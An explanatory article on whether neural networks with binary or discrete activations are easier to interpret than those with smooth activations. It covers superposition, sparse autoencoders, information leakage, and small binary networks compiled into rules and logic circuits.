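# Are neural networks with binary or discrete activations easier to interpret than networks with smooth activations?

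## Activation functions, features and what it means to interpret a unit

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many smaller ones, called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies its numerical inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, which the next layer of units takes as an input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody decides in advance what the hidden units, those between the input and the final output, should respond to, so interpretability researchers have to work it out afterwards. Some have proposed making this easier by changing the activation function so that each hidden unit is either on or off.

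On/off units are older than smooth ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, trace them to the binary threshold units of McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. Researchers later smoothed the threshold into an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, because a step has zero slope almost everywhere and so provides no useful gradient for training. In deeper networks, the ReLU then replaced the sigmoid. It outputs zero when a unit's total input is negative and the total itself when it is positive. Most networks now use ReLU, GELU or a close variant in their hidden layers, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025).

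### One unit under five activation functions

A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and then outputs f(z), where f is the activation function. For example, a unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias −1 computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. The inputs (0.5, 1), (1, 0.8) and (2, 0) give z values of −1, 0.2 and 3.

| Activation function | Formula | z = −1 | z = 0.2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
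| Step (Heaviside) | 1 if z ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | +1 if z ≥ 0, otherwise −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.16 | 0.12 | 3.00 |

Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Step and sign are both step activations and differ only in how they label their two output values. Sign equals twice the step minus one, so the next layer's weights and biases can compensate for the difference.

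A step sends the rest of the network the same output for the second and third inputs, although one barely crosses the threshold and the other clears it easily. The ReLU outputs for those two inputs differ by a factor of fifteen. Hendrycks and Gimpel write the ReLU as z multiplied by a step, which shows that a ReLU unit makes an on/off decision and also passes on the strength of its input. GELU makes that decision gradual. Its output is the average output of a random gate that lets z through with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero. At z = 0.2 the gate is open 58 percent of the time, so the GELU output is 0.12. At z = −1 the gate is still open 16 percent of the time, so a GELU unit that one might call off has a small negative output.

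Many current language models use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by a function of another. Such a unit can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat it as two features, one for each sign, and count only the 50 or so strongest activations in a layer as on. Someone has to choose a cut-off before "on" has a meaning in these models, whereas a step activation has one built in.

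### Binary activations, binary weights, sparsity and discrete codes

Four properties go under similar names, and having one of them does not commit a network to the rest.

*Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (Leblanc and Germain, 2022) defines a binary-activated network as one whose hidden units each have two possible outputs. Its weights and final prediction can be any real numbers. Discrete activations can also have more than two levels. In *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations*, Baluja (2018) trained units with 2 to 256 output levels.

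A unit's weights are the numbers that multiply its inputs. A binary weight is typically −1 or +1, and a ternary weight can also be 0. Such weights save memory but do not make the outputs discrete. For example, a ReLU unit with weights +1 and −1, no bias, and inputs 0.7 and 0.4 outputs 0.3. Binary weights are easy to confuse with binary activations because, as Baluja remarks, most earlier research had binarized both together, largely to run networks on small devices.

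Activations are sparse when few units are on at once, whatever values the active ones take. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to enforce sparsity, the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations at their continuous values and sets the rest to zero. A layer of step units, by contrast, can be quite dense, with half its units on for any given input. If a layer is both binary and sparse and turns out to be easy to interpret, sparsity may be the reason.

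A discrete code represents the state of a whole layer as one vector, or a few, picked from a learned list (a codebook). If the layer picks one vector from a list of 1,000, it has 1,000 possible states, and a patient person could describe each one. A layer of 512 step units has 2⁵¹² possible states, roughly 10¹⁵⁴, so a reader has to interpret the units one at a time.

The question of whether on/off units are easier to interpret concerns binary activations and, by extension, discrete codes. Weight precision and sparsity are relevant when they might explain a result that seems to come from the activation function.

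### Features and superposition

Interpreting a unit means saying what its activation stands for, usually called a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. The term is hard to define, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects what the model does with that concept. A single unit can carry a feature, and so can a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across many units. For example, in networks that represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender.

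Elhage and colleagues argue that single units are worth examining because the activation function distinguishes them from other directions. If a layer has no activation function, one can mix its values with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, without changing what the network computes. The individual values change completely, so they cannot have meant much. Arbitrary mixing can no longer be undone this way when the activation function acts on each unit separately, as step, ReLU and GELU do. This makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

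A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one describable concept. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere. Changing its activation would also move the model's output towards or away from blue things. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

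Superposition, the leading explanation of such units, means that a network represents more features than it has units (or dimensions) by letting features share them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, are stored in one number h = f₁ − f₂. When h is 1 the first feature is present, when h is −1 the second is, and when h is 0 neither is. A pair of ReLUs, applied to h and to −h, reads both features back correctly except when both are present, because then they cancel. If each feature is present independently in one input in a hundred, both are present in one in ten thousand, and the ReLU readout accounts for about 99 percent of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for 50 percent, however rare the features are. A single step unit could not hold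 this code because it has only two values and h needs three.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues store two features along the two axes of a two-unit layer, then rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles in a two-dimensional space, and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of evidence.

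### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features do share units, a researcher can try to pull them apart with a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present. Training penalizes the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the fᵢ, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. At the word "bank" in a sentence about mortgages, an ideal SAE might return a strong "finance" feature, a weak "buildings" feature and almost nothing else. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. Each of their fᵢ is the output of a ReLU unit, a weighted sum followed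 by an activation function, so the choice between on/off and continuous outputs also applies to the SAE's own features.

A transcoder is built in almost the same way as an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, again through a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives its loss as the squared error of that prediction plus a sparsity penalty. Suppose a layer receives a vector for "Paris" and adds information about France. An SAE on the output would detect a "France" feature. A transcoder could have one feature that activates on "Paris" and contributes "France", which would describe the step from one to the other. But an accurate imitation may not work by the same mechanism as the original, a caution that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) takes from the researcher Chris Olah.

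These tools sometimes recover the original units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features were near copies of individual neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these copies made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations, and the share was higher in larger models.

### Four senses of "easier to interpret"

In the narrowest sense, a unit is interpretable if it has a short, true description. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as interpretable as transcoder features. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse. A label that fits the strongest examples can thus be wrong about the many weaker ones. A step unit gives the same output for every input that switches it on, so its description has to fit all of them.

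A second sense of interpretability is whether a person can follow the whole model from input to prediction. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), calls this simulatability and distinguishes it from decomposability, the intelligibility of the parts. Leblanc and Germain adopt something close to simulatability. They ask whether a non-expert could understand a decision from the predictor alone, and they consider the network's width, depth, number of input variables used and number of nonzero weights, all of which measure only its size. Readable parts do not help much if there are too many of them. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point about rules, which may each be simple, but nobody can work through a very large number of them in their head.

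A computer can analyse a small network with step activations exactly, even if nobody knows what its units mean. Each first-layer unit in Leblanc and Germain's networks divides the input space with a flat boundary. With a step activation, the unit in the table is on wherever 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 1. Several units together cut the space into finitely many regions, and the prediction is constant within each. For small networks of this kind, Leblanc and Germain could compute SHAP values, a standard measure of how much each input contributed to a prediction, by a method that is usually too slow to run. The unit's rule is easy to put into words if x₁ is a person's income and x₂ their debts, but if x₁ and x₂ come from other hidden units that nobody has managed to name, the rule is just as exact and has no such description.

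In the last, practical sense, a unit is interpretable if changing it has the effect that its description predicts. Barez and colleagues break this into three tests. Switching the feature off should remove the concept from the model's behaviour (necessity), switching it on by itself should produce the concept (sufficiency), and nothing unrelated should change (specificity). A good description is not enough to establish any of these, since, as Shi and colleagues stress, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. Description scores in general also call for caution. Shi and colleagues report that when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including how well descriptions predict a feature's activity.

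## The argument that on/off units are easier to read

The argument for on/off units starts from the claim that a continuous unit can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active but no identifiable meaning when it is weakly active. Researchers have made parts of this argument for small networks that predict from tabular data, language models with codebooks, and sparse autoencoders whose features can only be 0 or 1.

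1. A continuous feature is often clear when it is strong and unclear when it is weak. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, start from this observation about SAE features.
2. The exact strength of a feature can carry information that no description of the feature mentions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, raised this worry about neurons, and Quirke and colleagues apply it to SAEs.
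3. A unit with two states has no weak range and no room for such information. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, make this point about the vectors in a codebook, which they call codes.
4. A person can describe a layer with finitely many states in the way one describes the state of a program. This too comes from Tamkin and colleagues, and Leblanc and Germain rely on a similar idea when they divide the input space into finitely many regions.
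5. So discrete units are easier to read.

### Clear when strong, unclear when weak

Quirke and colleagues illustrate premise 1 with a continuous transcoder feature from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They ranked the inputs that activate the feature by strength and looked at examples from each decile (tenth) of the ranking. In the top seven deciles, the feature activates on several kinds of words and symbols inside docstrings, the explanatory notes that programmers write in Python code. In the bottom three, it also activates in a wide range of text unrelated to code. A language model given examples from the whole range described the feature as "Special characters and symbols used for various purposes", followed by a list of purposes. That description is too general for a reader to guess that the stronger activations occur in docstrings.

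Bricken and colleagues measured the same pattern in a feature that responds to Arabic script, which they chose partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. When the feature is strongly active, 98 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) are in Arabic script. When it is barely active, 25 percent are. But Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training text, so even a weak activation makes Arabic script almost 200 times more likely than usual. Weak activations of this feature are therefore informative, though they don't reliably indicate Arabic script.

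Two features are too few to establish a general rule. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions of more than 500 features on ten examples from each decile of activation strength. Descriptions that a language model wrote from the strongest examples were less accurate in the lower deciles. Descriptions written from the whole range lost less accuracy there, but some were too broad to be useful. Premise 1 therefore holds for many features, although part of the loss in accuracy comes from describing features by their strongest examples.

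### How much information the strengths can hold

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, of which 10 are active on some input. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000, so specifying which ones are on takes log₂(2.6 × 10²³), or about 78 bits. If each active feature also has a strength with 256 possible levels, the ten strengths take 8 bits each, or 80 bits in all, which is about half of the 158-bit total. A reader with a perfect list of what the features stand for can decode the first 78 bits. The list helps with the other 80 only if it also covers what a stronger or weaker activation means.

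Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, did a similar sum for an SAE trained on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. This SAE has D = 25,000 features, of which about L₀ = 65 are active at a time, and the calculation allows B = 7 bits for each strength:

bits ≤ L₀ × (B + log₂ D) = 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405

The strengths account for 455 of these bits, or about a third. The formula gives an upper limit because it also counts bits for the order in which the active features are listed, which carries no information. Without those bits, the choice of features takes about 650 bits and the strengths' share rises to 41 percent.

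Both sums measure capacity. The rest of the network might ignore most of the 256 levels, and then nothing would be hidden in them. But Tamkin and colleagues show that a simple computation can read several messages out of a single strength x. Suppose the next layer computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 and acts on whichever is largest. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. One feature could represent three unrelated things in this way, and someone who looked only at its strongest examples would find just one of them.

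Elhage and colleagues trained language models with the softmax linear unit, a new activation function that preserves a large activation in a single neuron but shrinks a pattern spread over many. More neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a layer norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed this loss. They suspected that some features were getting through the activation function as small values, which the layer norm then enlarged, and called this smuggling. One of them checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the layer norm than before it. The check was not blinded, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

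Better evidence comes from concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then uses its concept values to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. Researchers use the term leakage for any information about the label that the values carry beyond the concepts themselves. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. One model that reads continuous concept activations remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its activations must have carried information that a reader could not have learned from the concept names.

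### What a two-state unit rules out

In the same test, a "hard" model, which turns each concept into 0 or 1 before predicting the label, stayed at or near chance. Premise 3 predicts this result, although the two models differ in more than the form of their concept values.

For a single unit, premise 3 is true by definition. Quirke and colleagues build a binary SAE by keeping the k largest activations and replacing each positive one with 1. In Tamkin and colleagues' work, a code is a fixed vector that the layer either adds to its output or leaves out. With either kind of unit, a reader doesn't have to work out whether an activation of 0.52 means that the feature is present, or whether a higher value means more confidence or more of what the feature represents. Tamkin and colleagues raise both questions about continuous features.

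But an on/off unit still has to treat each input that used to produce a weak activation as either on or off. Arabic script makes up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature from Bricken and colleagues is active. A step unit that switched on for the same tokens would therefore be wrong about a fifth of the time, and each mistake would affect the next layer as much as a clear case. A threshold high enough to raise the Arabic share to 98 percent would miss all the Arabic text that the feature detects only weakly. Cutting a continuous feature in two thus produces a unit that either responds to unrelated inputs or misses relevant ones, so the argument works only if training with on/off units leads to different and better features.

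Limiting each unit to one bit also doesn't prevent several units from carrying hidden information together. Papers on concept bottleneck models disagree about whether hard models leak this information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says they cannot, because they learn their concepts separately from the task and pass on only binary values. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says they can, through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. The arithmetic favours the second view wherever the task can influence the concepts, since seven on/off units have 128 joint states, enough to give each of 100 classes its own pattern, whatever the units are named.

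### A layer as the state of a program

Premise 4 relies on a comparison with software. Programmers try to keep separate pieces of information in separate places, and a setting in a program is either on or off. Tamkin and colleagues write that neural networks instead mix many pieces of information in continuous vectors, so that "no feature is ever truly *off* inside of a network". Features are active to varying degrees, which greatly increases the number of ways they can interact. To address this, they replace a layer's activations with the sum of the k most similar codes from a codebook. The codebook then determines every state the layer can be in, according to a plain-language summary from the Stanford AI Lab.

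Taken literally, the remark is true of GELU units but not of ReLU units or the top-k rule, which can switch a feature off completely. Programs also contain many continuous quantities, such as temperatures and prices, which cause no difficulty because somebody has named the variable and stated its unit of measurement. Elhage and colleagues also use the software comparison, but to argue that following a line of code requires knowing what its variables represent.

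Discrete codes greatly reduce the number of possible states. Tamkin and colleagues calculate that a layer of 1,024 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, can transmit 16,384 bits, whereas a choice of 8 codes from a codebook of 10,000 transmits 91. But 91 bits still allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states, so a reader has to interpret the 10,000 codes one at a time, as with step units, and combine the descriptions of whichever eight are active. This works only if each code means the same thing in every combination, which Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity. They note that an ordinary SAE with continuous strengths also has this property, since its output is a sum of features. So when several codes are active at once, the reader relies on additivity, and having finitely many states helps little.

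If only one code is active at a time, a reader could describe every state, but each description might cover a whole situation without showing what it shares with others. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw this when they trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With a moderate number of active features, the features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. With very few active features and a very large dictionary, they looked like complete digits copied from the data.

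### What the argument takes for granted

Even with all four premises in place, the conclusion depends on assumptions that the premises leave out.

One assumption behind the argument is that removing activation strengths also removes the unclear information they carried. That information might instead move to other units. In the example with 1,000 features, a binary layer with 24 active features has more possible states than a continuous layer with 10 active features and 8-bit strengths, so the pattern of additional active units could carry everything the strengths did. If binary training removed the unclear weak activations but produced new unreadable units elsewhere, that would count against the assumption. Quirke and colleagues report such units in their binary transcoders, some of them active on more than half of all tokens, and suspect that the information moved there.

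The argument also assumes that an on/off unit represents one concept, but a unit that transmits only one bit can still switch on for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tamkin and colleagues concede that a code may represent several features, and that the meaning may lie in combinations. For example, codes 1 and 2 together could mean happiness, and codes 1 and 3 cars. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model in which a single on/off neuron predicts better when it represents two concepts than when it represents one. One could test the assumption in a real network by examining a random sample of the inputs that switch each unit on. If the samples for many units fell into unrelated groups, the assumption would be false.

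The argument also assumes that activation strengths are dispensable. Paulo and colleagues offer some support for this. They reason that because an SAE feature is off nearly all the time, one could predict most of its variation by guessing its average strength whenever it is on and zero otherwise. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to find patterns in data such as text, ignores strengths by default on the grounds that researchers do not yet understand them well, but it still finds them useful for producing good descriptions of features. Some properties also come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues give sentiment as an example and suggest that a network could use different codes for different levels.

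How readable on/off units are when they represent a graded quantity depends on their arrangement. Seven units can represent eight levels of sentiment, from 0 to 7, if they stand for "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on, and each unit then has an obvious description. Three units are enough if they store the level as a binary number, but then the last unit is on at levels 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is not a concept a person would recognize. A tight limit on the number of active units favours the second arrangement. To test whether a model's predictions depend on how strongly its features are active, one could replace every active feature's strength with that feature's average and measure how much worse the predictions become.

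Finally, the argument assumes that making units binary doesn't reduce accuracy too much or add too many units to read. Between networks of equal accuracy, this assumption fails if the binary one leaves more to interpret in total. Quirke and colleagues found that their binary SAEs and transcoders reproduced the model less accurately, and they warn that the best size for a binary version might be too large to train. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove under simplified assumptions that forcing an SAE to be monosemantic increases both the number of features it needs and its error. Their result is about monosemantic features in general, so it applies to on/off features to the extent that those are monosemantic.

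*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for keeping some leakage for the same reason. A model that has to recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales must get that information from the values of its other concepts, so it will fail if those values carry only what their names describe. In an experiment on bird photographs, having a short list of concepts hurt performance more in models that restricted leakage than in models that allowed it. A network that learns its own on/off units has an advantage here because it can use one for scales, if it has a unit to spare.

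## Reading small binary networks as rules and logic circuits

A person is most likely to be able to read a finite-state network like a program when the network is small and predicts from tables of data. The inputs already have names, such as income or age, and a network with a handful of step units has few enough states to list.

### What the first layer settles

The step units in the first layer divide the input space into regions along flat boundaries called hyperplanes. The layer's output, such as (+1, −1), identifies the region that contains the input. Later layers receive only this output, so the network's prediction is constant within each region, though several regions can share the same prediction.

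Leblanc and Germain derive a lower bound on the training error from this. Within a region, the best constant prediction is the average label of the training examples there, and the error that remains is the variance of those labels. For the mean squared error over the whole training set, this gives:

training error ≥ sum over regions of (share of examples in the region) × (variance of their labels)

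Suppose four houses cost 1, 2, 4 and 5 hundred thousand dollars. A unit that separates the two cheap houses from the two expensive ones leaves a variance of 0.25 on each side, so the bound is 0.25. If the unit instead groups the houses costing 1 and 4 together and those costing 2 and 5 together, the bound is 2.25, and no later layers can bring the error below that. Each later layer has a similar bound, which is never lower than the previous layer's because merging regions cannot reduce the variance within them.

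This means that the network can only distinguish between inputs that fall in different regions of the first layer, so a list of those regions covers every distinction it can make. Such a list wouldn't be enough for a layer of ReLU units, which also passes on how far an input lies beyond each boundary. The list can be long. Ten lines can divide a plane into 56 regions, and ten hyperplanes can divide a space of ten or more dimensions into 1,024.

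Leblanc and Germain's training algorithm, the Binary Greedy Network, uses the bound as a guide and adds one unit at a time:

1. It fits a linear regression to find a direction in which the labels increase. In their experiments, they allow at most two nonzero weights, so each unit reads at most two inputs.
2. It sorts the training examples along this direction, tries every possible threshold, and keeps the one that leaves the least variance on the two sides.
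3. It sets the unit's output weight from the average label on each side, subtracts the unit's contribution from the labels, and fits the next unit to the errors that remain.

They prove that every new unit lowers the training error. After adding one, the algorithm removes earlier units at random and refits them, keeping a replacement only if the error falls. When more units stop improving results on held-out data, it can freeze the layer and build another on top. The algorithm uses no gradients, so it doesn't need the straight-through estimator, the made-up slope that other methods use to train step units.

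### A house-price model with five thresholds

Leblanc and Germain demonstrate the result on a dataset of house prices in California, which describes each block of houses by eight inputs. They first trained a regression tree of depth three, which asks three yes/no questions in a row and then predicts a price. They then grew a network until it was at least as accurate as the tree. It needed five units and three of the eight inputs. The predicted price starts at $100,000, and each condition that holds adds a fixed amount:

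| Condition | Adds |
|---|---|
| Median household income is above $65,460 | $127,000 |
| Median income in thousands, plus 0.59 × median house age, is above 63.56 | $101,000 |
| Median household income is above $28,200 | $60,000 |
| The block has more than 622 bedrooms | $36,000 |
| Median house age is above 20 years | $27,000 |

Take a block with a median income of $40,000, a median house age of 30 years and 700 bedrooms. It meets the last three conditions, so the prediction is $223,000. If the income were $46,000, the block would also meet the condition that combines income and age, because 46 + 0.59 × 30 = 63.7, and the prediction would rise to $324,000. A reader can see why the prediction changes, and that a $6,000 difference in income should not change it that much.

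The paper's text gives bedrooms as the second input of the combined condition, but the formula uses age. Such an error is easy to catch in a model with five conditions.

Leblanc and Germain repeated the comparison with deeper trees:

| Tree depth | Most leaves possible | Tree's test error | Network's units | Network's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.6413 | 5 | 0.6358 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5779 | 7 | 0.5849 |
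| 5 | 32 | 0.5291 | 8 | 0.5020 |

The number of leaves in a tree can double with each level, while the network needs only one or two more units. Leblanc and Germain also argue that the network is easier to reason about because each condition adds the same amount regardless of which other conditions hold. In a tree, the effect of a higher income depends on the branch.

These arguments are reasonable, but they don't settle which model is easier to read. To follow one prediction, a reader answers three questions in the depth-three tree, but checks five conditions and adds up the results in the network. The network also distinguishes more cases. Its five conditions have 32 on/off patterns, of which 18 can occur (an income above $65,460, for example, always meets the other two income conditions), while the tree has at most eight leaves. Leblanc and Germain did not test either model with human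 readers.

The five-unit model is also far from the most accurate one. When the algorithm was free to keep adding units, it built a network with 158 units and an error of 0.32, about half the five-unit model's error. A person could still work through 158 conditions for a single house, but would struggle to hold the whole model in mind.

On seven datasets, they compared their algorithm with five other training methods, most of them designed for step activations. It had the lowest error on three: house prices, diabetes and car parking. It did worse than the best competitor on the other four, most clearly on hourly bicycle rentals, where its error was about twice as high. Some of its wins are largely due to weak competitors. On house prices, the best competitor had an error of 1.65, much worse than even the five-unit model. The comparison also included no ordinary ReLU network, so it cannot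 show how much the step activations themselves raise or lower the error.

### A step unit as a truth table

If a step unit's inputs are also binary, one can replace its weights with a truth table. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that is on when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

where A, B and C are each 0 or 1. Going through the eight combinations gives a simple rule. If C is off, at least one of A and B must be on, and if C is on, both must be. The decimals no longer matter, since a unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 has the same truth table.

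The rule is a majority vote of A, B and the opposite of C. A minimal reason for an output is a set of input values that guarantees the output, but would not if any value were removed. This rule has three minimal reasons for being on: A and B are on, A is on and C is off, or B is on and C is off. Most people would find this list easy to read.

The list of minimal reasons grows quickly with the number of inputs. In an ordinary majority vote of n inputs, where n is odd, every group of (n + 1)/2 inputs is a minimal reason. A vote of 21 inputs therefore has 352,716 minimal reasons, the number of ways to choose 11 inputs from 21. *∂𝔹 Nets* (Wright, 2023) puts the number for 50 inputs at over 100 trillion.

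Such a list is too long for anyone to read, although "at least 11 of the 21 inputs are on" describes the same unit completely. A computer can use a third form, a decision diagram, which reads the inputs one at a time and keeps only the information needed to determine the output. For the vote of 21, that information is how many inputs so far were on and how many were off. Both counts are between 0 and 10 until one reaches 11 and settles the vote, so the diagram represents the vote exactly with 11 × 11 = 121 nodes.

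A short sentence can describe this unit only because its 21 inputs have equal weight. If the weights all differed, the shortest complete description might be the weighted sum that the unit already computes. A step unit with binary inputs always has an exact logical form, but even a form small enough for a computer to handle may not help a person understand the unit.

### Whole networks as circuits

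Shi, Shih and colleagues convert a whole network by turning each unit into a small circuit and connecting the circuits as the units were connected. The combined circuit matches the network exactly, but a computer may still need an impractical amount of time to answer questions about it. They therefore compile it into a restricted kind of circuit called a sentential decision diagram, which lets a computer count the inputs that produce a given output in time proportional to the diagram's size.

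Step activations make an exact conversion to a circuit possible, but the circuit can become enormous. Converting even a single unit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the weights are whole numbers, the size of the unit's diagram grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs times the total size of the weights and threshold, so low-precision weights keep it manageable. Shi, Shih and colleagues tested this on single units that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 256 black-and-white pixels. With two digits of precision in the weights, the units were 98.6 percent accurate. With five digits, all ten attempts at conversion ran out of memory.

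They also converted a small image network with two filter layers and one output unit. They trained it with sigmoid activations, then replaced these with step functions. The network distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74 percent accuracy, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The circuit is too large to read directly, so they used it to compute the shortest minimal reason for a single decision. For one image of a zero, the reason was three white pixels. As long as these three are white, the network classifies the image as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels are.

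This explanation is short and exactly true, but it is nothing like a person's reason for seeing a zero. Shi, Shih and colleagues kept the three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a one, and the network still classified the image as a zero. They conclude that the network had found pixels that separate the training images well but had not learned the conceptual difference between the digits. The explanation was useful because it exposed a serious weakness, though it did not make the network's behaviour any more sensible.

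The circuit can also be used to measure properties of the whole network, such as its robustness. Shi, Shih and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to tell ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18 and 96.93 percent. Averaged over all possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's classification, but only 3.62 to alter the second's. On real test images the difference was smaller, at 4.47 against 2.61. The second network, being less robust, would have been the worse one to use, but its circuit was easier to read because it had only 203 nodes, against 1,298 for the first.

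### Proving properties without reading anything

A researcher can check whether a certain failure is possible without compiling the network. The researcher writes the network as a logical formula, then adds the conditions that an input differs from a given image in at most k pixels and that the network gives the two different labels. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a formula, then looks for such an input. If the solver proves that none exists, changing up to k pixels cannot change the image's label.

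In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues published an exact encoding of this kind for binarized networks, in which both weights and activations are binary. According to *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), it works only for small networks. A later paper by Jia and Rinard, cited in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), is about making exact verification of binarized networks efficient. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues did the same kind of analysis on networks made of logic gates. They encoded robustness and fairness over all inputs, not just around a single example, and tested the method on five datasets.

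Proofs like these are an advantage of discrete networks, especially where a mistake would do serious harm. But a bank could prove that changing an applicant's sex never changes a network's loan decision and still not know why the network rejected a particular applicant.

### Networks trained to turn into logic

Some researchers design networks that become logical programs after training. Wright's networks use soft bits, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that count as true when they are above 1/2. Rounding such numbers to 0 or 1 can easily change what a network computes. For example, multiplication is a common continuous substitute for AND, but 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so two inputs that count as true produce an output that counts as false. Wright's operations give the same result whether one rounds the inputs beforehand or the output afterwards, so the logical program makes the same predictions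 as the trained network.

In a toy example, a network learned to predict whether a person wears a T-shirt or a coat. When its only input was whether the person is outside, the program simplified to "when outside wear a coat, otherwise wear a t-shirt". Wright then added four inputs for very cold, cold, warm and very warm weather. The new program computes a weighted total for each garment and switches on that garment's output if the total is at least 11. One rule Wright reads from this program is that a person wears a coat if they are outside and it is cold but neither warm nor very warm.

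Seeing where this rule comes from takes some arithmetic. The coat total does not depend on being outside, because the program adds the same amount either way. On a day when it is cold and the other three conditions are false, the coat total is 14, so the coat output is on both indoors and outdoors. Being outside matters only because it lowers the T-shirt total from 11 to 9, which switches the T-shirt output off. Indoors, both outputs are on. The program has only five yes/no inputs, but a reader still has to compare two sums to find out what one of them does.

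On small real tasks, Wright's networks did about as well as ordinary ones. They classified iris flowers with 93.9 percent accuracy, against 93.8 percent for an ordinary network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 105,840 one-bit weights reached 94.0 percent, against 98.6 percent for an ordinary network that had the advantage of greyscale images. Wright says the one-bit network was too small for the task because a larger one did not fit in memory.

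*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach for tabular data, with networks that learn IF-THEN rules built from AND, OR and NOT operations. The paper reports relevant, readable rules for medical and industrial examples.

### Logic gate networks

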